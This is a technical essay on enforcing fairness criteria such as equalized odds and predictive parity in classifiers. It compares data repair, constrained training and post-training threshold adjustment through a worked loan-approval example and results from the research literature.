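minimize error(Q), subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y)| ≤ ε for every group g and label y

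Each group's TPR must be within ε of the overall TPR, and likewise for FPR. Q is a randomized classifier. For each applicant, it draws one classifier from a set, with a probability assigned to each, and applies it. Varying the slack ε traces a curve of the best trade-offs between accuracy and equalized odds. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) studies this trade-off with information theory. Predictive parity does not fit this form because it concerns a rate among accepted applicants, and the classifier determines who is accepted. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) makes the same point.

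Each absolute value stands for two inequalities, so two groups and two labels give eight. The Lagrangian adds all eight to the objective, each with a multiplier λ that is at least zero:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ (gapₖ − ε)

Here gapₖ is the signed difference in inequality k. Agarwal and colleagues treat L as the stake in a game. One player chooses Q to make L small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers to make it large, with a cap C on their sum. If Q breaks a constraint, the opponent can put the whole of C on it. If Q breaks none, the opponent's best choice is to set every multiplier to zero, and L is just the error. With a high enough cap, the game therefore settles on the most accurate Q that satisfies the constraints. The algorithm approaches this equilibrium in rounds:

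1. Set the multipliers from the violations accumulated so far, so that a constraint that earlier classifiers often broke gets a large one.
2. Convert the multipliers into costs for each example.
3. Train a classifier that minimizes the total cost.
4. Measure its gaps on the training data and add them to the accumulated violations.
5. Stop if, judging by the average of all rounds, neither player could gain more than a small number ν by changing its choice. Otherwise, start another round.

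The final Q draws with equal probability from the classifiers of all the rounds.

In step 2, rejecting a repayer costs 1 and accepting a defaulter costs 1, as usual. Accepting someone from group g with label y also carries a charge:

charge(g, y) = λ(g, y) / P(g, y) − (λ(A, y) + λ(B, y)) / P(y)

where λ(g, y) is the multiplier for a rate that is too high minus the one for a rate that is too low. For each label, the charges balance across the groups. Repayers from A make up 30% of the loan applicants and repayers from B 15%, so a charge of δ for accepting a repayer from A comes with a discount of 2δ for accepting one from B.

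### Twenty-six more errors

Suppose the lender's learner is group-blind. FPR is then equal whatever it does, because defaulters have the same spread of scores in both groups, so only the charge δ for repayers matters. Without charges, accepting all high scorers avoids 45 errors on repayers and causes 11 on defaulters, which saves 34. The charge applies to 36 repayers from A and the discount to 9 from B, so the saving becomes 34 − 36δ + 18δ = 34 − 18δ. For middle scorers, the same calculation gives −3 + 6δ. The learner accepts each score when its saving is positive:

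| Charge δ | Scores accepted | TPR in A | TPR in B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | High | 0.60 | 0.30 | 56 |
| 0.50 to 1.89 | High and middle | 0.90 | 0.70 | 59 |
| 1.89 to 4.25 | Middle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93 |

With the slack set to zero, training starts with no charge and a TPR gap of 0.30 in A's favour, so the charge rises. When it reaches 0.50, the learner starts accepting the middle scorers too, but the gap is still 0.20, so the charge keeps rising. Once the charge passes 1.89, the learner drops the high scorers, the gap becomes −0.10, and the charge falls. From then on the charge hovers around 1.89, and the learner accepts only middle scorers in about two rounds out of three, because two gaps of −0.10 offset one of 0.20.

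The result is the same classifier that a group-blind repair of the credit scores led to. It accepts every middle scorer and a third of high scorers, and makes about 82 errors, compared with 56 for the best unconstrained group-blind classifier. Both classifiers approve loans for 45 repayers, but the constrained one also approves about 37 defaulters, while the unconstrained one approves 11.

A lender that can use group membership makes fewer errors. Its errors rise from 50 to 71 under equalized odds, so barring group membership adds 6 errors without the constraint and about 11 with it. The blind lender can't reject high scorers from A alone, so it rejects high scorers from both groups. On average, this denies loans to six of B's nine high-scoring repayers, even though the constraint is meant to help B's repayers.

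The law may still require a classifier to make decisions without using the group, since some laws forbid treating otherwise similar people differently because of their group. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on artificial data in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. In one case, with constraints on both error rates, their classifier's accuracy was 0.80 when it could use the group and 0.75 when it could not.

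Reweighing cannot produce the blind lender's fair classifier. Agarwal and colleagues note that their procedure can generate the same weights as reweighing, but in the loan example those weights correspond to δ = 0.25, which is too small to change any of the blind lender's decisions. No other positive weights for the four combinations of group and label would make it accept middle scorers and reject high scorers either. The reductions approach produces that classifier because, once δ exceeds 1, it penalizes accepting a repayer from A more than rejecting one, so the learner treats A's repayers as people to reject.

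The lender also has to randomize, because the only deterministic rules here that satisfy equalized odds accept everyone or no one. Tang and Zhang likewise found in one example that a randomized classifier came much closer to equalized odds than a deterministic one of similar accuracy. The lender has to draw a rule separately for each applicant. If it drew one rule and used it for everyone, TPR would differ between the groups by 0.20 or 0.10, depending on the rule.

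To get a deterministic classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search, which tries many values of the charges and keeps the classifier with the preferred trade-off. In the loan example, this means choosing a row of the table. With four groups, a grid for equalized odds has six dimensions, which they consider impractical to search.

### Does the constraint hold for new applicants?

Equal rates in a training sample almost never mean exactly equal rates in the population, and they may not even be a sensible goal for the sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sample with two truly positive people in one group and three in the other. A deterministic classifier's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if it accepts all five people or none of them.

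The guarantee for the reductions approach therefore includes terms for sampling error. Let n be the number of training examples and m the number with a given group and label. If the lender aims for a tolerance c and trains with suitable additional slack, then with high probability, for most common families of classifiers,

error ≤ lowest error within the tolerance + 2ν + a term of order 1/√n

gap ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/C + a term of order 1/√m

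The gap here is the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. The last term depends on the number of people in the rarest combination of group and outcome, not on the size of the whole data set. For the 30 repayers from B, 1/√m is 0.18, and it would take 3,000 of them to reduce it to 0.018. The other terms shrink with more computation. With C = 10 and ν = 0.01, the cap alone adds 0.10 to the permitted gap, and the proven upper limit is 35 million rounds. The algorithm stops as soon as it reaches the chosen ν, but it trains another model in every round, which would take a lot of computation for a large neural network.

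A flexible learner searches through many classifiers, so it also has more chances to pick one whose gap is small in the sample but not in the population. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, in some cases, the gap in the population grows with the number of classifiers the learner can choose from. Their remedy is to train with the constraint on half of the data and use the other half to correct the finished classifier's decisions. The correction sets only four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, so a small gap after correction is unlikely to be due to chance. The limit on the final gap then no longer depends on how flexible the learner was.

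*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) adds a test that can block a classifier's release. The user chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit for it and an acceptable probability of exceeding that limit. In an example from UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about the method, the user types an equation that requires the false negative rates of men and women to be within 0.1 of each other. The algorithm works much like Luo and colleagues' algorithm, but tests a finished classifier instead of a representation. If the upper confidence limit on unfairness, calculated from held-out data, is higher than the user allows, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

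This controls the probability of releasing an unfair classifier, but it can take a lot of data. Suppose a classifier showed no gap in TPR or FPR among the 200 loan applicants, and the lender had used none of them for training. If the acceptable probability of failure is 5% for the two rates together, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use, would still allow a true TPR gap of up to 0.33. To lower the limit on both gaps to 0.10, the lender would need about 440 repayers and 440 defaulters from each group.

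Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting whether each would have a grade average above 3.0. Their algorithms reliably enforced all five fairness definitions they tried, including equalized odds. Fairlearn, the software for the reductions approach, violated at least one definition, as did an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues. Some versions of the test rely on reasonable approximations, so their guarantee is also approximate.

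All these results assume that the training data are correct and come from the population on which the classifier will be used. When Islam and colleagues introduced errors into the training data, fairness methods applied before or during training often missed their targets.

### Why exact learning is hard

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee also depends on step 3 always finding the classifier with the lowest total cost. Finding it is easy with three credit scores but can be practically impossible with many features.

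Woodworth and colleagues prove that equalized odds can make it computationally hard to train linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. Without this constraint, training is normally feasible if the learner minimizes hinge loss, a substitute for the error rate that also penalizes correct predictions too close to the cut-off. With the constraint, the learner needs exponential time in the worst case to come within 1/8 of the lowest hinge loss that any fair linear classifier achieves while keeping its own TPR and FPR gaps below 1/8. This holds even if the learner may return a randomized or nonlinear classifier. The proof relies on a standard type of assumption, that a certain problem about logical formulas is hard. It constructs one group from a prediction problem that is hard under this assumption, and the other from two kinds of people, in such proportions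 that fairness requires accurate predictions in the first group.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a lender's own data may be easier, but it explains why practical methods use approximations. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees in their experiments. Both minimize smooth substitutes for the error rate, so the guarantee does not strictly cover those results.

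### Distance from the boundary

Zafar and colleagues approximate the fairness constraint because an accept-or-reject decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, which makes error rates hard to optimize. For false positives, they give each accepted defaulter a value based on their distance past the decision boundary, and everyone else a zero. The constraint keeps the covariance between this value and group membership close to zero.

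Zero covariance means that the number has the same average in both groups, but their FPRs can still differ. Suppose two groups of equal size have 100 defaulters each. If the classifier accepts ten defaulters from the first group, each 0.1 past the boundary, and one from the second who is 1.0 past it, the covariance is zero but the first group's FPR is ten times the second's. The covariance can also be nonzero when the FPRs are equal. In the loan example, accepting only high scorers gives an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, and all the accepted defaulters are equally far past the boundary. But the formula averages over all 100 members of each group, including repayers, and there are 4 accepted defaulters in A and 7 in B, so the covariance is not zero. Calculating it among defaulters alone would fix this second problem.

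*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes an even simpler proxy, which replaces every decision with the classifier's score. Very low scores for some people can cancel out acceptances of others. Woodworth and colleagues instead propose a constraint on correlations, which makes learning linear predictors tractable. The constraint is equivalent to equalized odds if the features, group and label jointly follow a normal distribution, but is generally weaker otherwise.

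On the COMPAS data, where "positive" means reoffending, constraining both error rates reduced the FPR gap between black and white defendants from 0.18 to 0.03. The TPR gap fell only from 0.30 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.661. Zafar and colleagues suspect that 2,639 training examples were too few to estimate the covariance well. Their solver is also not guaranteed to find the best classifier.

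Constraining only one error rate can widen the gap between groups in the other. In one artificial data set, constraining only the true positive rate raised the gap in false positive rates from 0.25 to 0.55. Equal opportunity carries this risk because it equalizes only the true positive rate.

### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) also train a classifier against an adversary that predicts each person's group. This adversary receives only the classifier's score and the true label, whereas the adversary of Madras and colleagues received a whole representation. If the score does not help predict the group beyond what the label alone allows, the score satisfies equalized odds, and so do decisions made by applying the same cut-off to everyone.

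Both models learn in small steps that reduce their losses. The classifier first removes from its usual step the part that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving its own predictions does not help the adversary. It then adds a step that increases the adversary's loss, scaled by a number α.

On census data, this brought women and men close to equalized odds while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%:

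| | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The TPR gap closed almost entirely because the classifier recognized fewer high-earning men. High-earning women gained almost nothing.

As with Madras and colleagues' method, the guarantee depends on having the best possible adversary. An adversary restricted to linear functions, for example, removes only linear relationships. The proof also requires both models to converge and the adversary's loss to meet conditions that, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell concede, most neural networks do not meet. At first, their own training often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α over time helped, but they warn that poor settings can quickly make training diverge.

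### Access to the training process

The reductions approach places the fewest requirements on the learner, which only has to allow a different penalty for errors on each example. The adversarial method needs a model trained with gradients, and Zafar and colleagues' method needs one with a decision boundary and a convex loss. All three methods require each person's group during training, even if the finished classifier never uses it.

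Training constraints also require someone who can retrain the model. A high-confidence algorithm can certify the classifier it returns, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it cannot regulate an existing classifier that a third party trained. A lender that buys its credit model from a vendor can change only how it uses the model's scores.

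## How do adjustments after training enforce equalized odds?

A lender that cannot retrain its model can still set a separate rule for each group about which scores to accept. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose these rules so that equalized odds holds exactly and the lender loses as little accuracy as possible. The lender needs the scores, groups and true labels of past applicants to set the rules, but only a new applicant's score and group to apply them.

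### Finding a common point

Each cut-off puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. If the lender draws a cut-off at random for each applicant, the group's rates are the average of the rates at those cut-offs, weighted by the probability of drawing each one. Random cut-offs let the lender place a group at any point between its ROC curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal are also possible, but they are worse than guessing.

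Equalized odds puts both groups at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. In the loan example, A's curve is above B's everywhere except at the two ends, so the overlap is simply B's region. The population has 110 defaulters and 90 repayers, which gives

errors = 110 × FPR + 90 × (1 − TPR)

This is a linear function, and the region is a polygon. Finding the best point is therefore a linear program, and its solution is at one of the corners:

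| Common FPR | Common TPR | Loans to defaulters | Repayers rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 11 | 63 | 74 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 44 | 27 | 71 |
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The best common point has an FPR of 0.40 and a TPR of 0.70. B reaches it by accepting high and middle scores. No single cut-off takes A there, because the point is below A's curve. For each applicant from A, the lender instead draws one of three rules: accept only high scores (probability 0.60), accept everyone (0.34) or accept no one (0.06). Then

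FPR = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.40

TPR = 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.70

Errors rise from 50 to 71 out of 200. The lender still makes 63 loans to repayers on average, but 12 of those now go to B instead of A. It also makes 21 more loans to defaulters, all in B. The error total and the unequal precision (0.72 in A, 0.43 in B) match those of the best classifier on the degraded credit scores.

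These probabilities give A's low and middle scorers the same 0.34 chance of a loan, although 20% of the low scorers and 60% of the middle scorers would repay. Other mixtures reach the same point. For example, the lender could choose randomly among three rules: accept high and middle scorers (probability 0.60), accept everyone (0.16) or accept no one (0.24). High and middle scorers would then each have a 0.76 chance of a loan, and low scorers 0.16. Xian and Zhao (2024) note in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* that infinitely many randomized classifiers reach such a point when one group's curve encloses the other's. A lender can therefore choose the mixture that is easiest to defend.

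With a finely graded score, two cut-offs per group are enough to equalize odds. The lender accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for applicants in between. It doesn't need to randomize if the two groups' ROC curves meet at a useful point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated risk score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared cut-off of 0.50, the FPR is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its FPR to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. Precision in the second group falls from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

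Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds because it requires only equal TPRs. If the ROC curves are continuous, one fixed cut-off per group achieves it. Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds earned less than equal opportunity because it requires the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group with the least informative scores.

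The method works less well when a vendor supplies only decisions, which the lender can confirm or reverse with chosen probabilities. If the lender starts from the most accurate group-aware classifier in the loan example, its best choice is to confirm 38% of A's acceptances and all of B's, and to reverse 6% of B's rejections. This produces about 76 errors, with a TPR of only 0.34 in both groups.

### When is an adjusted score the best possible?

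With three-level scores and known groups, every classifier that satisfies equalized odds makes at least 71 errors, no matter which stage of development produces it. This follows from a general result by Hardt and colleagues. If the score is the true probability of a positive label given the features and the group, then some rule that uses only the score and the group is as accurate as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

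The proof starts with the best fair classifier, which may use every feature. It then replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same score and group. Once the score and group are known, the features carry no further information about the label, so this swap doesn't change the joint distribution of group, label and prediction. Error rates and accuracy therefore stay the same.

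Real scores only estimate the true probability. For these, Hardt and colleagues prove that a suitable adjustment achieves

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

For people with the same group and label, we can compare the share whose estimated score is above a cut-off with the share whose true probability is above it. Here d is the largest difference between these two shares across all groups, labels and cut-offs. If d is 0.02, the adjusted classifier's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points above the best possible. The bound does not require every individual's score to be accurate.

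Woodworth and colleagues show how badly adjustment can perform when the model does not supply good probabilities. Suppose half of all people are positive, group membership matches the true label for 95% of people, and another feature matches it for 90%, independently of the group once the label is known. A learner that minimizes errors predicts from the group alone, because the group matches the label more often when the two disagree. Since its decisions depend only on the group, an adjustment can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, which produces errors half the time. Yet a classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds with a 10% error rate.

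This failure does not contradict the optimality result, because it comes from discarding the probabilities. A learner that estimated probabilities would score people in the mostly positive group 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the other feature, and people in the other group 0.32 or 0.01. A separate cut-off for each group would then recover the other feature exactly.

Using probabilities does not fully solve the problem. In a second example by Woodworth and colleagues, the learner can use only one feature and again picks group membership. It minimizes squared error, which normally leads to probabilities, but no later adjustment can recover the information it ignored. Tang and Zhang prove more generally that a constraint during training can do at least as well as a later adjustment when the training method can use all the features. How much this matters depends on how good ordinary scores are.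 Cruz and Hardt did not encounter these failures in a large test on tabular data, reported in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023).

### Allowing a small gap

Cruz and Hardt also extend the linear program to allow approximate equality. Each group gets a point within its own region, and the two points may differ by at most r in FPR and at most r in TPR. The program still minimizes total errors, and every constraint is still linear.

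In the loan example, B stays at an FPR of 0.40 and a TPR of 0.70, while A moves towards its own curve. Each 0.01 increase in the permitted gap, r, prevents one error, until A reaches the curve at r = 0.10 and the lender makes 61 errors. The lender then accepts all of A's high scorers, two-thirds of its middle scorers and none of its low scorers, so chance affects only 30 people, compared with all 100 applicants from A under exact equality. With more finely graded scores, the remaining randomness can also disappear, as it does at r = 0.05 in an example by Cruz and Hardt.

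### Adjusting without each applicant's group

Some lenders can't record or use an applicant's group, so newer methods use a prediction of it instead. For equalized odds, a second model estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each of the four combinations of group and true label.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the most accurate group-blind classifier and decide which of its decisions to reverse. They give each decision a bias score, which measures how much of the gap between groups its reversal would close relative to the accuracy it would cost. The TPR gap in the loan example starts at 0.30 in A's favour:

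| Credit score | Original decision | TPR gap closed by reversing all | Errors added | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Reject | 0.10 | 3 | 6.7 |
| High | Accept | 0.30 | 34 | 1.8 |
| Low | Reject | 0.20 | 51 | 0.8 |

The lender first reverses the decisions with the highest bias score and accepts all middle scorers. To close the remaining gap of 0.20, it must reject two-thirds of the high scorers. The resulting rule makes about 82 errors and is the same one that the reductions approach reached during training.

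The FPR needs no correction in this example. In general, equalized odds requires two bias scores, s₀ for the FPR gap and s₁ for the TPR gap, and the lender reverses a decision when a₀s₀ + a₁s₁ > 1. Chen and colleagues choose a₀ and a₁ on a validation set that has labels and groups. In one of their simulations, tightening the permitted gap from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed, so two scores don't give a fixed order for correcting people.

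Xian and Zhao reach a similar rule through a linear program that also handles more than two classes. For each possible decision, they take the predicted chance that it is wrong and subtract a weighted sum of the applicant's four predicted probabilities, one for each combination of label and group. The applicant gets the decision with the lower total. Training the prediction models requires labels and groups, but fitting the weights does not, because it uses the predicted probabilities instead. The result can be fair even if the models are not as accurate as possible, but they must be calibrated, meaning that among people with the same predicted probabilities, the actual shares of the four combinations match those probabilities. Yang and colleagues use predicted group membership in a similar way for several protected attributes at once.

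According to *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024), the fairness guarantees of both earlier methods hold fully only as the amount of data grows without limit. Hou and Zhang's adjustment keeps the gap below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, for any sample size and any distribution of the data. They also show that very strict limits can leave a group-blind classifier with almost no predictive value, because errors in predicting the group add to errors in predicting the label.

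### Different treatment and chance

With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this a violation of individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. The loan example is harder to defend because middle scorers from A are more likely to repay than those from B (60% against 36%). Yet every middle scorer from B gets a loan, while one from A has a 0.34 chance under the first mixture.

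One reply is that individual fairness is not enough either, since giving everyone the same outcome satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues concede that their adjustment can amount to a kind of affirmative action. They defend it by arguing that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the lender, which can pay for better data. This is only partly true in the loan example, because A's repayers share the burden by losing 12 loans. Better information about B would reduce that loss.

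The adjustment also cannot depend on why a score differs between groups, because it uses only the joint distribution of group, label and score. Hardt and colleagues construct two populations in which this distribution is identical. In one, the score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment. Many people would want to correct the first score and leave the second alone, but the method changes both in the same way. Any other method that relies only on these three variables has the same limitation.

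A separate objection is that randomization may give two people with identical records different outcomes. Xian and Zhao accept that this may be unjustifiable in criminal justice, but they attribute the randomization to the goal of optimal fair classification rather than to their algorithm. A constraint during training can also lead to randomized decisions, as the reductions approach showed.

A lender can avoid some of the practical problems by deriving the random draw from a fixed code for each application. The same application then always gets the same answer, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. The code must differ between people with the same score, or they will all get the same draw. Randomness can also be hidden in software. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that a widely used tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, gave different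 results in otherwise identical runs until he fixed the seed for its random draws.

### Labelled data and changing populations

Even methods that don't need to know a new applicant's group need past records that include groups and labels. These records may be scarce or biased, and a lender usually doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Small samples make the adjustment imprecise, and they have the same effect on a constraint applied during training. The lender should fit the cut-offs on people who were not in the model's training data, because the model's scores tend to be more accurate for its training examples than for new applicants.

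Hardt and colleagues reply that their method needs less data than most alternatives. It requires only counts of people by group, label and score, which an organization could release with formal privacy protection. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested a harder case, with models trained on synthetic data generated under such protection. The equalized-odds adjustment was stable across privacy levels, while a variant designed to preserve calibration was much less reliable.

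An adjustment fitted to past applicants may stop working when the population changes. However, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds still holds, as it did with the degraded credit scores, if only the groups' base rates change. Precision and acceptance rates do shift. If B's base rate rose from 0.30 to 0.50, its precision would rise from 0.43 to 0.64 and its acceptance rate from 0.49 to 0.55.

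Other changes can also make the adjustment fail. *Retiring Adult* (2021) applied models adjusted for equal opportunity in one US state to other states, and both fairness and accuracy changed unpredictably. Over time, by contrast, violations of equal opportunity stayed almost constant on most tasks, even as accuracy fell. A lender that expands into a new region, or whose vendor retrains the model, therefore has good reason to measure the error rates again and refit the cut-offs.

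## Why is predictive parity hard to enforce at any stage?

A lender can check predictive parity more easily than equalized odds, because it needs to know only whether the people it accepted repay their loans. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) cite this as an advantage in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, but they found little earlier work on enforcing the criterion. The difficulty is arithmetical, so it affects data repairs, training constraints and post-training adjustments.

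TPR is the number of repayers a lender accepts divided by the number of repayers in the group. The data fix the denominator, so accepting one more repayer from A always raises A's TPR by 1/60. Precision divides the same count by the number of people the lender accepts, which depends on the lender's decisions. How much accepting one more repayer raises precision therefore depends on how many loans the lender has already made and how many went to defaulters. TPR and FPR are linear functions of the decisions, while precision is a ratio of two linear functions.

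### No thresholds give the loan applicants equal precision

| Scores accepted | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| High and middle | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Deciding at random for applicants exactly at the cut-off gives values between those in these rows. Any threshold rule therefore has a precision of at least 0.60 in A and at most 0.5625 in B, so no pair of thresholds gives predictive parity as long as both groups get some loans. Weighting the four combinations of group and label only moves the group-aware lender's thresholds, so it cannot give predictive parity either.

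A group-blind lender cannot reach predictive parity with any rule. Its false positive rate is the same in both groups, so its true positive rate in B would have to be 3.5 times that in A to offset the difference in base rates. But the highest ratio it can reach is 3, which it gets by accepting only low scorers.

A lender that knows the group can bring A's precision down to 0.5625, but only by rejecting some of A's best applicants while accepting its worst. The rule that does this with the fewest errors accepts all of A's middle and low scorers and 72% of its high scorers. About 89 people in A get loans, and 50 of them repay. The lender rejects 10 high scorers who would repay and accepts 39 of A's 40 defaulters, so A's TPR (0.83) is lower than its FPR (0.97), which is worse than guessing. Total errors rise from 50 to about 77, compared with 71 under equalized odds. B doesn't benefit, because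 it gets the same 16 loans as before.

The lender can avoid a gap in precision with fewer errors (52) by lending to nobody in B. Precision in B is then undefined, so there is nothing to compare. Any method for predictive parity needs a rule against this.

Allowing a small gap in precision between the groups helps. With a gap of 0.05, the lender can accept all of group A's high and middle scorers and 90% of the group's low scorers. It then makes about 66 errors and no longer rejects anyone in favour of a worse applicant from the same group.

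### When are group thresholds enough?

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies how to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision across groups. If a score is calibrated within a group, the precision of any rule based on it is the average score of the people the rule accepts. No such rule can equalize precision in every case. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.60, everyone in group B scores 0.30, and these scores are calibrated. Any rule the lender bases on them will have a precision of 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B.

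Canetti and colleagues prove that if the same score values occur in every group, separate thresholds can give all groups any common precision between the highest base rate and the highest score. The loan example does not meet this condition, since the highest calibrated score is 0.90 in A and 0.5625 in B. Even when groups share all their score values, a single threshold generally equalizes precision only if the lender accepts nobody below the top score.

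Equal precision can also require a stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group. If one group has mostly high scores and another mostly low ones, a shared threshold gives the first group higher precision. To close the gap, the lender has to relax the threshold for the higher-scoring group or tighten it for the other. Canetti and colleagues call this "blatantly unfair". Equal opportunity usually requires the opposite adjustment, as in the loan example.

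Zeng and colleagues ask when the most accurate classifier under predictive parity is a set of group thresholds. They show that it always is if

lowest precision in any group ≥ highest base rate in any group

where the precision is that of the most accurate classifier without a fairness constraint. The loan example narrowly fails this test, with 0.5625 against 0.60. The test is easier to pass when bad loans are expensive, because a lender that accepts only people above a high cut-off has a precision at least that high in every group where it lends. In the loan example, though, a cut-off above 0.5625 would leave B with no loans.

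If the condition fails and the group with the higher base rate is a small enough minority, then under mild technical conditions no set of thresholds is optimal. With thresholds, the lender would have to be very strict with the majority to match the minority's precision, and would reject many qualified people. The lender makes fewer errors overall by lowering the minority's precision instead, accepting less qualified people from that group in place of the most qualified. Zeng and colleagues call this within-group unfairness. Their algorithm, Fair Bayes-DPP, first checks whether the condition holds and issues a warning if it doesn't.

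When the condition holds, the algorithm estimates each person's chance of a positive label and tries a range of thresholds for one group. For each of these thresholds, it finds the ones that give the other groups the same precision. It then keeps the combination with the lowest weighted error. The search is easy because precision never falls as a threshold rises.

Enforcing predictive parity can then require only a very small loss of accuracy. In one simulation, the groups had base rates of 0.20 and 0.60, and the condition barely held (0.613 against 0.60). Zeng and colleagues measured disparity by adding up how far each group's precision was from the overall precision. Their method reduced this disparity from 0.113 to 0.038, while accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.778. They also trained models to recognize attributes in more than 200,000 photographs of faces. For the label "attractive", the disparity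 between men and women fell from 0.169 to 0.075 with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss depends on how far apart the base rates are and how well the score identifies positive people in the group with the lower base rate.

### Fixing the precision in advance

The ratio also complicates methods that search for a fair classifier during training. If two classifiers each satisfy equalized odds, a lender that picks one of them at random for each applicant satisfies it too. Predictive parity can fail in such a mixture even when both classifiers satisfy it. For example, the rule above has a precision of 0.5625 in both groups. A second rule, which accepts everyone in B but only the low scorers and an eighth of the high scorers in A, has a precision of 0.30 in both groups. A lender that uses each rule for a random half of applicants has a precision of 0.49 in A and 0.34 in B, because the second rule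 accounts for most of the loans in B but not in A. This problem affects the reductions approach, whose final classifier is this kind of mixture.

The problem goes away if someone chooses the common precision q beforehand. A precision of at least q in a group with base rate p means

p·TPR ≥ q × (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

When q is fixed, this inequality is linear in TPR and FPR, and mixing two rules with precision q gives another rule with precision q. A program can then find the best q by trying many values.

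*Classification with Fairness Constraints* uses this idea to give what it describes as the first guarantee for predictive parity. The method requires the lowest group value to be at least a fraction τ of the highest. For a chosen step ε, it solves up to τ/ε separate problems (80 if τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01), each confining every group's value to a narrow range, and keeps the most accurate solution. If the probabilities are known exactly, this solution makes no more errors than the best classifier that meets the requirement, and it misses the requirement by at most ε. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated, and estimation errors weaken both parts of the guarantee.

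On the German credit data, the method constrained the false discovery rate (1 minus precision). It brought the rates for men and women to a ratio of about 0.99, lower to higher, compared with at most 0.85 for the other methods. On the census data, the unconstrained classifier already had a ratio of 0.84, so that data set was a weak test.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) also tries a range of values for q, but works with a finished model. For each q, a linear program picks a point under each group's ROC curve, as in the equalized-odds adjustment. The program requires a minimum acceptance rate in each group, which rules out lending to nobody. A second step reaches the chosen points by randomizing some of the model's decisions, changing as few as possible.

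They limited the gaps in acceptance rate, TPR, FPR and precision to 0.05 all at once. The table shows average results on test data for COMPAS, with two groups, and ACSIncome, a newer set of American income data, with five:

| Data set and method | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no adjustment | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, Xian and Zhao's equalized odds | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
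| COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ACSIncome, no adjustment | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome, Xian and Zhao's equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

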